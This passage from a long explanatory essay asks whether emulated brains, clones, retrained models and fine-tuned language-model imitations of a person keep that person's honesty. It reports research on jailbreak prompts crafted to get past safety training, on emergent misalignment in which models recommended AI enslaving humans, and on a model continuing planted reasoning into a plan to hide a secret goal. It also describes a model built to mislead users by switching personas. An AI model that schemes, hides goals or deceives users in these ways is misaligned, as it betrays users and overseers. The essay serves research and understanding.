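The model also gets some cell types wrong. Activating a cell type called Phantom triggers the feeding movement in living flies but has no effect in the model. Shiu and colleagues suspect that Phantom silences another inhibitory cell, which normally holds the movement back. Every neuron in the model is silent until something excites it, so Phantom had no inhibition to remove. Another cell type, Usnea, seems to act through neuropeptides, slow chemical signals that the model leaves out. Blocking a gene that cells need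 to process neuropeptides had the same effect on feeding as silencing Usnea.

The Phantom error would be worrying in a human emulation because being honest or self-controlled often means not doing something. If constant background inhibition held back certain impulses in the engineer's brain, a model with this error would have those impulses without the inhibition.

The wiring also came from one fly, and the tests used others. Agreement between the model and the tests therefore shows that the model captured something flies have in common, although even genetically identical flies behave differently. It doesn't show whether a model can keep what is particular to one individual, and the director wants to know whether the program has done that for one engineer.

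Researchers can sometimes infer behaviour from a connectome without simulating it. Kyllmann and Keesey describe two groups of visual neurons in the fly that respond to small objects. The connectome showed that each group excites a cell that inhibits the other group, so the arrangement could work as a switch. It also showed connections from neurons involved in aggression, so researchers predicted that the fly's aggressive state would affect the switch. Experiments then confirmed that aggression depends on the switch. The director would like to make this kind of inference in advance. Researchers could make it for the fly because earlier experiments had established what several of the cells do, but nobody has comparable knowledge of the cells behind a person's honesty.

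The embodied flies of 2026 are harder to assess. Eon Systems reports the same neuron and synapse counts as Shiu and colleagues, one of whom lists the company as a present address. But in the map Shiu's team used, the neurons that carry commands from the brain to the rest of the body are incomplete. A simulated fly's leg movements therefore probably depend partly on software its builders added, and a lifelike walk might come mostly from that software. Researchers could test this by shuffling the simulated brain's wiring and seeing whether the walk changes. Until someone publishes such a test, Mineault's verdict that nobody has uploaded a fly seems right.

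### The same wiring with different cells

*Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues, 2024) models a smaller part of the fly's brain, the circuits that detect motion, with 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections. The connectome fixed the wiring but left 734 numbers unknown, such as how fast each type of cell reacts and how strongly its synapses act on each other type. The researchers set these by training the model to estimate motion in video clips. They made 50 models this way, all with the same wiring, and compared the best ten with 26 earlier studies of living flies.

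Some cells in the fly's eye and brain respond more to brightening and others to dimming. Together, the ten models correctly predicted this preference for all 32 cell types in which experiments had established it. Models with random values in place of trained ones also predicted it well, so the preference seems to depend mostly on the wiring and on which connections excite and which inhibit. But the random models poorly predicted which cells respond to motion and in which direction.

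Even the trained models differed in which direction of motion their T4c cells preferred. In living flies, these cells respond to upward motion. In one group of the 50 models they did the same, in another they responded to downward motion, and in another they had no preferred direction. The average error on the video task was 5.297 in the "upward" group and 5.316 in the "downward" group, a difference of less than half a per cent. The reversal arose earlier in the circuit, where two types of cell that inhibit T4c had swapped their preferences for brightening and dimming. A tester who saw only the scores on the video task could easily have chosen a model whose T4c cells preferred the wrong direction.

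Researchers can specify motion detection as a task and train for it, but no comparable method would work for the engineer's character. If the laboratory trained her emulation until it gave honest answers, that honesty would come from the training and would not be evidence that the scan had preserved her own.

Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025) develop a theory of this problem in *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*. They use two artificial networks, a teacher that represents a real brain and a student that represents a model of it. The networks have the same connections but differ in the properties of single neurons, such as gain (how strongly a neuron responds to its input) and bias (which raises or lowers its activity regardless of input).

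A loop of two neurons that excite each other shows why these properties matter. Suppose each neuron multiplies its input by its gain and passes the result on. If both gains are 0.9, a signal shrinks to 81 per cent of its size on each trip round the loop, and only about 1.5 per cent remains after 20 trips. If both gains are 1.1, the signal grows by 21 per cent a trip and is about 45 times as large after 20 trips. The gains therefore determine whether the signal dies out or keeps growing, but a wiring diagram would not show them. Large networks contain huge numbers of such loops. In a talk on the theory, *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, Beiran reported that the connectome is often not enough to determine a network's activity, even when the network also has to perform a particular task.

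Recordings can remove much of this uncertainty. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar trained the student to match the activity of a sample of the teacher's neurons, then checked its predictions for the others. They used several teachers, including one based on the circuit that controls movement in fly larvae and another on the system that tracks which way an adult fly is facing. With recordings from a small number of neurons, the student predicted the rest well above chance, but it failed without the connectome. The number of recordings needed depended on the dimensionality of the activity (roughly how many independent patterns it contains), not on the number of neurons in the network.

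A simplified network of 1,000 neurons, driven by only two shared signals, p and q, illustrates the reason. The wiring determines how each neuron combines the signals. One neuron receives 2p + q and another receives p + 3q. If recordings show that these inputs are 8 and 9, p must be 3 and q must be 2. Anyone with the wiring diagram can then calculate the input to the other 998 neurons, for example 4p − q = 10 for one of them. A million neurons driven by the same two signals would also need only two recordings, while 50 independent signals would need about 50. Without the diagram, the same recordings would be of little use, because nobody would know how the unrecorded neurons combine p and q. Even with it, predictions for those neurons would not be perfect, because each neuron's own gain and bias also affect how it responds to its input.

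This is partly encouraging for the director. If the laboratory recorded from some of the engineer's neurons while she was alive, he may use the recordings, because they are evidence about the source. But nobody knows how many independent patterns a human brain needs for a moral decision, and the recordings would also have to include the right ones. Activity recorded while she checked drawings might reveal little about what happened in her brain when a client offered her money.

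Researchers fit a student to recordings by repeatedly running it, comparing its activity with the teacher's and adjusting it. A laboratory that fitted the whole emulation this way would have run versions of it many times before handing it over, so the director could no longer claim to be predicting a system that had never run. Fitting small parts separately would avoid this problem.

Cells with different properties can behave in the same way. *Fast reconstruction of degenerate populations of conductance-based neuron models from spike times* describes a way to generate many model neurons that fit the same firing pattern, even though their conductances, which measure how easily current crosses the cell's membrane, often differ several-fold. A laboratory may therefore not need to measure every property of every cell, but it does need to know which combinations of errors cancel out and which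 add up, like the two gains of 1.1.

For mammals, modellers have data on only small pieces of brain. *Harnessing cortical geometry, wiring, and function as inductive biases* (2026) uses a dataset that gives the position, wiring and activity of each of nearly 12,000 neurons in the mouse's visual cortex. *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap* reports that artificial networks built from these data do better at decision tasks than networks built without them. This shows that cortical wiring is a good starting point for learning, but not that the networks act like the mouse. In *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations*, Sourmpis, Petersen and colleagues ran a more relevant test, of whether models of the cortex could predict what happens when an experimenter uses light to interfere with chosen neurons. Models with realistic biological constraints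 predicted the results under these new conditions better than standard networks did. Similar structure thus seems to help most in situations outside the record, which is where the director needs help, but the models predicted only brief activity in a piece of cortex. Kyllmann and Keesey estimate that a human brain has up to 850,000 times as many neurons as a fly's.

### Whether an emulation would want anything

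Mandelbaum has another doubt, which more accurate measurements wouldn't remove. On one theory of consciousness, experience depends on the specific biology of the brain, so a computer running the same processes would feel nothing. He thinks wanting something involves feeling a certain way, so an emulation without feelings might have no desires. It might have no beliefs either, since many philosophers hold that beliefs must work together with desires to produce action. Such emulations would be "giant calculators" that nobody knew how to control or motivate.

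The director fears that the program will be less honest than the engineer. Mandelbaum's argument implies that it might instead do nothing, but the argument is weak as a prediction of behaviour. He grants for the sake of argument that a computer can calculate everything that neurons do. If the emulation gets all of those calculations right, including the effects of neuromodulators, its simulated motor neurons will fire as the engineer's would have, and it will type what she would have typed. Whether it feels anything matters a great deal for how people ought to treat it. But a lack of feeling could change its behaviour only if feeling had effects that the calculations missed, and in that case the emulation would be inaccurate in the ordinary sense.

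### Checking the copy before it runs

Linssen and Koene define an emulation's fidelity as how closely its characteristics match those of the original person. They propose to measure it with a large set of tests. Some measure network activity, such as how often neurons fire and how much they fire together. Others are psychological tests of memory, planning, language and social behaviour, along with questions about personal memories. The emulation should match the original person rather than score highly, so a faithful emulation of a dyslexic person should also be dyslexic.

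They regard even a comprehensive set of tests as necessary but not sufficient. They also expect that uploading might itself change a person's personality, needs and goals, and suggest testing immediately afterwards, before the person has had time to change. This would help a laboratory that was free to run the program, but the director would have only the engineer's own scores and nothing to compare them with.

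Yudkowsky (2016) sets a different standard in *Faithful simulation*. A simulation is adequate if using it in place of the original would give nearly the same expected value for whatever purpose one has in mind. In symbols, if V is the value obtained, D the original and S the simulation,

|E[V(S)] − E[V(D)]| < ε

for some small ε. An exact match is out of reach, since small errors probably grow chaotically in a brain, so the standard has to say which differences matter. His example of one that does is a tiny, systematic error in how the simulation handles serotonin, which turns the person into a psychopath. Because the standard depends on the purpose, the same program could be adequate for routine load calculations and inadequate for work in which nobody checks its honesty.

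Yudkowsky would like a way to check a simulation without running whole brains, because someone who tests millions of simulated brains for ten seconds each may be creating and killing millions of people. He hopes it might be enough to verify single neurons, synapses and perhaps two interacting cortical columns (small blocks of brain tissue), since the whole would be accurate if every piece were. In a comment on the essay, the AI researcher Paul Christiano suggests testing the whole instead, by having a capable judge try to tell the simulation from the original using only their inputs and outputs.

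| Check | What it compares | Does the copy have to run? |
|---|---|---|
| Proofreading | The traced wiring and the original images | No |
| Tests of pieces | A simulated neuron or small circuit and living tissue | Only the piece |
| Network statistics | Patterns of firing in the emulation and in a brain | Yes |
| Psychological tests | The emulation's scores and the person's | Yes |
| Christiano's judge | The emulation's outputs and the person's | Yes |

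The director can use only the top two rows. Yudkowsky identifies the main weakness of testing pieces, which is that it can miss small errors that add up. Suppose that each of a million simulated synapses releases one unit too much or too little serotonin. If the errors are random, most of them cancel, and the total is typically off by about 1,000 units (the square root of a million). If every synapse releases one unit too much, the total is off by a million. In both cases each synapse is off by only one unit, so a tester who checked them one at a time, with a tolerance of one unit, would pass them all.

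Tests on earlier emulations of other people could partly make up for this. They would have a good chance of revealing an error in the laboratory's general model of a synapse, because that error would affect everyone the laboratory emulated. They would not reveal damage to one section of the engineer's brain tissue, or a trait of hers that depended on a detail those tests had never required.

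## Copies grown from the same recipe: clones, twins and retrained models

The laboratory tried to copy the engineer's brain as it was at the end of her life. It could instead have grown a clone from one of her cells, a baby with the same genes but none of her memories. The clone would have to learn arithmetic before she could learn to check a bridge. Genes and an upbringing are a recipe for a person, much as a training set and a learning algorithm are a recipe for a model, but following either recipe again doesn't reproduce the chance events of the first time.

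Suppose that a person's score for some trait is R + E, where R is the contribution of the recipe and E is the contribution of everything else, such as accidents of growth. If these accidents are independent, two individuals from the same recipe correlate at

Var(R) / (Var(R) + Var(E)),

where Var is the variance, a measure of how widely something is spread across the population. If accidents contribute nothing, the correlation is 1 and the engineer's score is also her clone's. To find out how much they contribute, researchers need many individuals from one recipe.

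### Animals with the same genes

Amazon mollies, a species of small freshwater fish, are all female, and their daughters are clones of them. In *Behavioural individuality in clonal fish arises despite near-identical rearing conditions*, Bierbach, Laskowski and Wolf (2017) studied 94 mollies from one clonal line, whose mothers were sisters from a single brood. They housed 31 fish alone from the day of birth, in compartments with sponge walls that let water through. Another 31 spent a week in groups of four before being moved to compartments, and the remaining 32 spent four weeks in groups of four. At seven weeks, each fish swam alone in a round tank on four different days while a camera recorded how far it went in five minutes.

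Stable differences between the isolated fish accounted for about 35 per cent of the variation in distance, although the researchers had expected these fish to behave alike. The rest was variation in the same fish from one day to another. The figures for the fish that had lived in groups were 35 and 29 per cent, so living in a group made no clear difference. These estimates are rough (the plausible range for the isolated fish is 13 to 52 per cent), but the clones varied about as much as fish of a related, genetically mixed species had in a similar test.

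In *The emergence and development of behavioral individuality in clonal fish*, Laskowski, Bierbach and colleagues (2022) photographed 26 isolated clones every three seconds during the day for ten weeks. The fish already differed consistently in swimming speed on their first day, and those that were fast in the first week still tended to be fast in the tenth. These differences probably began before birth, although the team could not rule out that something in the hours before each fish reached its tank caused them.

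A more recent experiment comes closer to the director's problem because it also recorded the clones' mothers. In *Born This Way*, Gallagher, Perkes and colleagues (2026) filmed 13 mothers for a week and then 107 of their offspring for up to four weeks. The identity of a fish's mother explained about 66 per cent of the variation in swimming speed, but only 2 per cent of the variation in time spent near a shelter. Yet the mothers' own behaviour predicted neither. Fast mothers did not have faster daughters, so the mothers' influence must have come from something else, perhaps hormones or nutrition. A detailed record of the source therefore did not help predict its clones' behaviour, although the comparison is imperfect because the mothers were adults and the daughters were very young.

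Gallagher and colleagues also raised some of the fish in water that smelled of a predator. On average these fish swam more slowly and stayed closer to shelter, but they differed from one another as much as the fish raised without the smell did. An investigator could have predicted the direction of the average change from what biologists know about prey, but not which fish would be the boldest.

Genetically identical mammals can also come to behave differently. Freund and colleagues kept 40 inbred female mice together in one large enclosure for three months (*Emergence of individuality in genetically identical mice*, 2013, reprinted with notes in Science in the Classroom's *New neurons stand out from the crowd*). Antennas recorded where each mouse went, and the researchers scored how widely and evenly it roamed. The variance in these scores rose 22-fold between the first and last quarters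 of the experiment.

That number overstates how far the mice diverged, because each score was a running total. Even if every mouse had roamed as much in each later quarter as in the first, the differences between totals would have grown fourfold and their variance 16-fold. But *Individual behavioral trajectories shape whole-brain connectivity in mice* reports a similar experiment with 38 mice that used a separate average for each period, and the differences still grew, as some mice kept exploring and others lost interest. The mice in both experiments lived together, so each was part of the others' environment, and that environment may have been quite different for a timid mouse than for a bold one.

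In *A neurodevelopmental origin of behavioral individuality*, Linneweber, Andriatsilavo and colleagues traced one such difference in fruit flies to a group of visual neurons that is wired differently on the left and right sides of the brain, more so in some flies than in others. Flies with more lopsided wiring were better at orienting towards an object. Silencing the neurons removed this relationship, and depriving one eye of vision improved the orientation of flies with symmetrical wiring. The asymmetry is not inherited. *What makes each of us unique?*, a review of research on individuality, reports that a random process determines which of two brain regions each of these neurons connects to, and that the number of such neurons ranges from 22 to 68.

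Nobody could have worked out a particular fly's asymmetry from its genome, but a good enough scan of its adult brain would show it. This is a strong reason to prefer scanning a finished brain to growing a new one. Some differences would be harder to scan. *A neural correlate of individual odor preference in Drosophila* found that genetically identical flies' preferences between two unpleasant smells correlated with the density of a particular protein at certain synapses, and a wiring diagram would not show that density.

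The evidence from cloned farm animals and pets is weaker. Archer, Friend and colleagues (2003), in *Behavioral variation among cloned pigs*, tested the food preferences, temperament and daily routines of two cloned litters, of five and four pigs, and two naturally bred litters of four. The clones grew up alongside the other pigs and varied just as much in temperament, according to the Progress Educational Trust's *Cloned pigs aren't identical*. With so few animals, a standard statistical test could not have detected a difference unless the variance within the ordinary litters was nearly four times that of the clones. So although the experiment shows that cloned pigs can differ, it doesn't rule out an effect of their genes. Later results conflict, as *Detour test performance of cloned minipigs from three different clone populations* notes, and some studies of dogs have found that clones behave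 alike. A breeder who clones a calm dog may therefore be more likely to get another calm dog than the pig experiment suggests.

### What one twin reveals about the other

Identical twins come from a single fertilised egg and usually grow up in the same home, so they share more of the recipe than the engineer and her clone would. Their scores on personality questionnaires typically correlate at between 0.4 and 0.5. For antisocial conduct, such as stealing and fighting, the correlation is often about 0.5 or a little higher, though it varies with the twins' ages and with who reports the behaviour.

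With a correlation of 0.5, one twin's score accounts for a quarter (0.5²) of the variance in the other's, leaving three quarters unexplained. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, so it falls to √0.75, or about 87 per cent, of its original value. Knowing one twin's score therefore narrows the range of likely scores for the other by only about 13 per cent.

Suppose a test of honesty has an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, and the engineer scored 130, higher than about 98 per cent of people. The best guess for her identical twin's score would be 115, with a standard deviation of 13. About 95 per cent of such twins would score between 90 and 140, and one in eight would score below average. The director would be right to expect more honesty from her twin than from a stranger, but it would be a mistake to hire the twin without an interview.

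Part of the gap between twins' scores comes from measurement error in the questionnaires. If the same person's scores on two occasions correlate at only 0.8, a correlation of 0.5 between twins' scores implies a correlation of about 0.63 (0.5 divided by 0.8) between their underlying traits. The range of likely values would then be about 22 per cent narrower, instead of 13 per cent, but the twin could still be very different from the engineer.

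### Training the same model again

A developer can repeat a model's recipe far more exactly than anyone can repeat a person's upbringing. The data stay identical, and the usual difference is the seed, a number that determines the program's random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples.

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT, an early language model from Google, 100 times on the same data to decide whether one sentence follows from another. All 100 models scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent on the usual test. But their accuracy ranged from 0 to 66.2 per cent on pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", which contain the same words but don't imply each other.

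The models had learned different rules that worked about equally well on ordinary sentences. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes two groups, one that used grammar and another that did little more than compare the words. The models' weights fall into the same two groups. Roughly speaking, a researcher can gradually change one model into another from its own group without it becoming inaccurate on the original task, but if the other model is from the other group, some of the models in between do the task badly.

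D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) named the general problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on the usual test but behave differently in use. The medical AI's two world models, which agreed about every usual patient, were an imaginary example, and the 100 BERTs are a real one. D'Amour and colleagues also found that models trained with different seeds could have nearly the same overall accuracy but differ in individual predictions and measured biases.

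BERT had no safety training, so these results don't show whether a tendency to refuse harmful requests would vary in the same way. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) tested this with 150 small language models. They pre-trained three models on each of 25 collections of training data, then made two safety-trained versions of each model, using the same examples in a different order. They gave every version 3,212 harmful requests worded to get past its safety training and recorded how often it failed to refuse each one. The table shows how closely pairs of models matched in which prompts succeeded, after a correction for sampling noise.

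| What the two models share | Average correlation across prompts |
|---|---|
| The same pre-trained model | 0.984 |
| The same data and seed, in separate pre-training runs | 0.844 |
| The same data, with different seeds | 0.811 |
| Neither the data nor the run | 0.779 |

Models trained separately on the same data were only slightly more alike than models trained on different data. Even the lowest figure is high because some prompts are easy to refuse and others succeed against most models. The differences between individual models depended mainly on the particular run, and were distinctive enough that responses to 50 random prompts could usually identify which of the 75 pre-training runs a model came from.

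The most surprising figure is 0.844. Chang and colleagues got it by repeating a run with identical starting weights and the examples in the same order, using only one of the 25 collections. Graphics processors don't always add numbers in the same order, which changes the rounding, and these tiny differences were apparently enough to change the course of training. In ordinary practice, then, a developer who repeats every deliberate step can still end up with a noticeably different model.

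These correlations are calculated across prompts, so they can't be compared directly with the twins' figures, which are calculated across people. A fairer comparison uses each model's overall rate of failing to refuse. Chang and colleagues attribute 49 per cent of the variance in these rates to the data, which implies that the rates of two models trained separately on the same data would correlate at about 0.49. That is close to the figure for human twins' personalities, but the match may be a coincidence, since the plausible range for the data's share is 12 to 70 per cent.

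A single model's overall rate typically differed by 3.44 percentage points from the average for models trained on the same data. If a developer used that model's rate to predict the rate of the next model trained on the same data, the typical error would be √2 times as large, or about 4.9 points. Using the average of many earlier runs would reduce the error to about 3.4 points, but no number of runs would reduce it further. Repeating the recipe many times gives a good estimate of the average and the spread, which might be enough for a company that plans to train hundreds of small models, but a developer who trains one large model still can't predict where in that spread its rate will be.

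The largest of these models had a billion weights, far fewer than today's leading systems have. Nobody has done the same experiment with leading models, because each extra run would be extremely expensive. The program that judged the models' answers also missed many refusals, but when two of the researchers labelled answers from four of the models by hand, models from the same run still agreed more.

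Fine-tuning can add further variation. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that the harmfulness score of a small Llama model after fine-tuning on ordinary instructions could be 0.73 or 0.82, depending on the random seed. This was the most extreme case, and part of the gap came from randomness in how the model generated its answers.

A rarer failure can vary even more from run to run. Some models fine-tuned to write insecure code also start giving harmful answers to unrelated questions, a problem called emergent misalignment. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) tested for it in GPT-4o and 12 open-source models, using several random seeds. It recurred in GPT-4o, but only two of the open-source models showed it consistently across seeds. One run without the problem is therefore weak evidence that the next will also avoid it. The models learned the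 coding task before they became misaligned, so a developer could lower the risk by stopping training earlier, even without being able to predict how any single run would turn out.

### Copies that start from a finished mind

None of this counts directly against the director's program, because the accidents that made the engineer different from any clone of her had already happened when the laboratory scanned her brain. A clone gets only R, while an accurate emulation gets both R and E, along with everything she had learned. The large differences between clones are a reason to copy the finished brain, since much of what makes an individual distinctive is missing from the recipe.

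They also show the risk of gaps in the scan. If the laboratory couldn't measure the density of some protein at her synapses and used an average from other brains, the emulation would lose whatever was unusual about hers. Many such substitutions would make it more like an average person, which could remove the unusual honesty the laboratory chose her for.

Chance events will also affect each copy of a finished mind differently once it starts running. The nearest equivalent in the comparison by Chang and colleagues is a pair of models built on the same pre-trained model. They resemble two copies of the engineer that take the same short course with the lessons in a different order. Such pairs correlated at 0.984 across prompts, so a little separate safety training barely changed the overall pattern of which prompts succeeded. Individual prompts were less predictable. Of the prompts that succeeded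 at least nine times in ten against one model, only 75 per cent did so against the other. The safety training was also short compared with a working life. The mice were still growing apart after three months, and a copy of the engineer that kept learning would have years in which to diverge.

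## Language models as imitations of people

The laboratory needed the engineer's brain to build its emulation. A firm that had only her emails, reports and letters could fine-tune a language model until it wrote as she did. This would copy her writing without copying whatever produced it, so it is a hard test of the premise that copying preserves what produces behaviour. Researchers disagree about how much of a person's character such training can capture, and they disagree in the same way about AI assistants in general, which learn mostly from text that people wrote.

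### Two accounts of what a model learns from human text

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), researchers at the AI company Anthropic, argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that a language model learns to simulate characters. Suppose that in a story, a colleague asks David to recommend her for a job he secretly wants. To continue the story, a model needs some representation of what David wants. Pre-training on huge numbers of such texts therefore teaches the model many characters, or personas. Later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, and people who use an AI assistant are mostly dealing with that character.

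If this is right, knowing about people helps predict how models will behave. Marks and colleagues expect a dangerous assistant to have familiar faults such as ambition, paranoia or resentment. In a new situation, an imitation of the engineer would do whatever the model had learned to predict of someone like her.

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), Yudkowsky argues that predicting a person is a different and harder task than being one. A person who multiplies 53 by 61 and writes "3,233 = 53 × 61" has done easy arithmetic. A model that predicts this text piece by piece must produce the 53 right after "3,233 =", so it has to find the factors. Similarly, people make mistakes without trying, but a model has to work out which mistakes a particular person will make. Yudkowsky concludes that it would be surprising if language models solved this prediction problem by thinking as humans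 do.

*Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, from the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes an actress who learns to predict each drunk in a bar as an individual. Learning this doesn't make her drunk, and being drunk would make her predictions worse. Yudkowsky and Soares think that a model trained to produce only kind words would also be performing, and that the system behind the performance would not be very human. They expect people's knowledge of one another to fail as a guide to what such a system does once it stops performing.

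One commenter on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* objected that its title makes a claim about what the models are, while its argument concerns only the task developers train them on. The commenter added that if the conclusion is only that models think differently from people, it should matter whether the task is different, not whether it is harder. Both objections seem right. The factoring example shows that training can keep rewarding a model for improving after it has become as clever as the people it predicts, but it doesn't show how the model will act in a new situation.

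The actress example doesn't show this either. She could stay sober and still play one of the drunks so well that she did whatever he would have done, even in unscripted scenes. The director would have no complaint about her, but he should worry about an actress who can play the engineer only in scenes like those she rehearsed, or who took the part for reasons of her own.

Marks and colleagues don't rule out that the model itself has aims and plays the Assistant to achieve them. At the other extreme, they say, it might resemble a computer's operating system, which runs the character and has no aims. There are also possibilities in between. Suppose developers train a model to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to play Alice, who knows and lies about it. Or it could normally play an honest Alice but switch to Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020, whenever somebody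 mentions the Olympics. The second system misleads its users although neither character lies, so a psychologist who interviewed Alice and Bob separately would conclude that both were honest.

An experiment with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 counts against the pure operating-system view. Researchers gave the model a text in which a user tosses a coin to choose between two tasks. The text stopped just before the result, so the next word belonged to the user, not the Assistant. When heads meant a problem about dice and tails meant planning to poison a city's water, the model gave heads a probability of 88 per cent and tails 1 per cent. Before its later training, the same model typically gave the two results about equal chances. The Assistant's preferences had somehow affected text outside the Assistant's part. Marks and colleagues say that the model itself may have acquired preferences, or that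 the Assistant's traits may have leaked into every character it plays. If such leaks are common, the firm's imitation of the engineer would have some traits of the commercial assistant it was made from.

### A narrow lesson that changes the whole character

Emergent misalignment, the spread of bad behaviour from a narrow task such as writing insecure code, has provided an unplanned test of the two accounts. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on thousands of requests for help with code, each paired with a reply that contained a security flaw and didn't mention it. The resulting model gave misaligned answers about a fifth of the time on a selected set of questions unrelated to code. Some answers recommended that AI enslave humans.

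Marks and colleagues explain this by asking what sort of character would have written such code. The calculation below applies Bayes' rule to invented figures. It multiplies each character's initial probability by the chance that the character would hide a flaw, then rescales the results to add up to 100 per cent.

| Character | Probability before | Chance of hiding a flaw | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
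| Honest | 90% | 0.1% | 6% |
| Careless | 9% | 5% | 31% |
| Malicious | 1% | 90% | 63% |

A single example of code with hidden flaws makes the malicious character the most likely of the three, and that character would also give malicious answers about other subjects. But if the user had asked for insecure code, perhaps for a lesson on security, all three characters would probably have supplied it, so the example would hardly have changed their probabilities. This is consistent with experiments on inoculation prompting, in which researchers train a model on the same code but add an explicit request for the flaws, and the model does not become broadly misaligned.

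Evidence from inside the models supports the same conclusion. Wang and colleagues found a pattern of activity in GPT-4o that is linked to the misaligned behaviour. Researchers can strengthen the behaviour by turning this pattern up, or suppress it by turning the pattern down. The same pattern is active when the model reads quotations from morally dubious characters. Anthropic has found similar patterns for other traits and calls them persona vectors. Fine-tuning on bad code thus seems to have shifted GPT-4o towards a kind of character it could already represent.

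This is good evidence that models organise their behaviour by character. It is weaker evidence about what lies behind the character, because Yudkowsky and Soares can say that the training merely gave the actress a different part. The persona account explained emergent misalignment after the result had surprised researchers, which is less impressive than forecasting it correctly. The account must also explain why most of the open-source models in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* did not consistently become misaligned.

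The effect also shows a difference between an imitation and a person. If her firm had made the engineer copy out faulty code for a month, she would hardly have begun to favour enslaving humanity, because her character did not depend on what her latest work suggested about her. A fine-tuned model can still represent many other people, and a few thousand new examples may be enough to make it imitate one of them instead of her. The firm might cause this by accident if it trained the model to write reports faster and some of the sample reports cut corners.

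Some of the characters a language model can imitate are fictional machines. Marks and colleagues describe a test in which somebody wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's private reasoning, a remark about being careful not to reveal a secret goal. The model continued with a plan to hide its goal of making paperclips, a stock example in stories about AI takeover. They think it extremely implausible that training had given the model this goal, and the opening words already implied that it had a secret one. But the firm's imitation of the engineer will also learn at some point that it is a program. She left no writing about being one, so the model may draw on science fiction instead.

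### What a model says and what it does

If a model's character works like a person's, its answers to a personality questionnaire should help predict how it behaves, as people's answers do to a modest extent. Han and colleagues tested this in *The Personality Illusion* (2025) and found that the traits models reported did not reliably predict their behaviour in tasks. Telling a model to adopt a personality changed its questionnaire answers as intended, but had little or inconsistent effect on what it did. This fits Blandfort and Pawar's finding that models describe their own general tendencies poorly. The director could therefore learn little about the imitation's honesty by interviewing it, even if he were free to do so.

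Unhuman behaviour is a problem for the simplest version of the persona account. Marks and colleagues reply that in such cases the model is trying to play a humanlike character and failing. When someone asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8, it reasoned that this was correct, answered that it was incorrect, and then apologised. They suggest that the model was combining two conflicting beliefs about the Assistant, that it knows arithmetic and that it says "no" to questions that look like tricks. This explanation is plausible, but a false load calculation is equally dangerous whether it comes from the character or from a failure to play it. The explanation also makes the persona account harder to refute and less useful for forecasting.

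### Digital twins and the 85 per cent score

The firm wants an imitation of one particular woman, and researchers have now tested digital twins of thousands of individuals. The best-known study is *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), in which an AI interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. The participants also filled in surveys, played economic games for real money and took part in five psychological experiments, then repeated these measures two weeks later. The revised paper uses Claude Opus 5.5, a recent Anthropic model. The researchers gave it various kinds of information about each person, with the questions it had to predict removed, and had it answer as that person would.

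An early version of the study became famous for a score of 85 per cent on the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) warns that this was a normalised score and not the share of questions the model got right. People don't always give the same answer twice, so Park's team divided the model's accuracy by the accuracy with which participants reproduced their own answers after two weeks. The last column below shows the revised paper's figures after the same division.

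| Source of the answers | Correct answers (per cent) | Normalised score (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35.0 | 44 |
| The sample's most common answer | 59.3 | 75 |
| Model given only demographic facts | 60.4 | 76 |
| Model given the interview | 69.4 | 87 |
| Model given the interview and surveys | 72.8 | 92 |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5 | 100 |

A machine that gave everybody the most common answer would get a normalised score of 75 per cent, so the model's 92 per cent is less impressive than it sounds. A fairer measure is how much of the gap between that machine and the person's own consistency the model closes. It closes 13.5 of the 20.2 percentage points, or about two-thirds, which is still a substantial success. With the interview alone, it closes half.

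A model's accuracy in predicting a person's answers can exceed that person's own consistency. Suppose someone answers "yes" to a question nine times in ten, at random. Two of her answers will agree with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 82 per cent, but a model that always predicts "yes" will be right 90 per cent of the time. Dividing 90 by 82 gives a normalised score of about 110 per cent, even though the model never predicts her "no" answers.

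Park and colleagues also looked at where the correct answers came from. In their interviews, participants stated the answer to about one in ten survey questions and gave grounds for inferring it in about four in ten. For example, a participant who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. Such inferences are useful, and a clever biographer makes them too, but they work less well for situations unlike anything in the interview.

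The economic games were closer to the director's concerns, because the participants' choices had consequences. The extra information didn't help in these games. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model's average error was 0.29 when it was given interviews and surveys, and 0.27 when it was given only demographic facts. Predicting the sample's average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28. The participants' own choices differed by only 0.21 from one occasion to the next, so more accurate predictions were possible. The simulated people's choices were also closer to the most profitable ones than real people's were. A model with this bias might not have predicted the engineer's most famous act, which was to report a mistake at her firm's expense.

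### Right about the group, wrong about the person

Another test used *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025), a public dataset of over 2,000 people's answers to more than 500 questions, collected so that others could build digital twins of them. For *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), Peng, Gui and colleagues invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies and put the studies' questions to their twins. Each twin was a language model with all of one person's earlier answers in its prompt. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share a news article.

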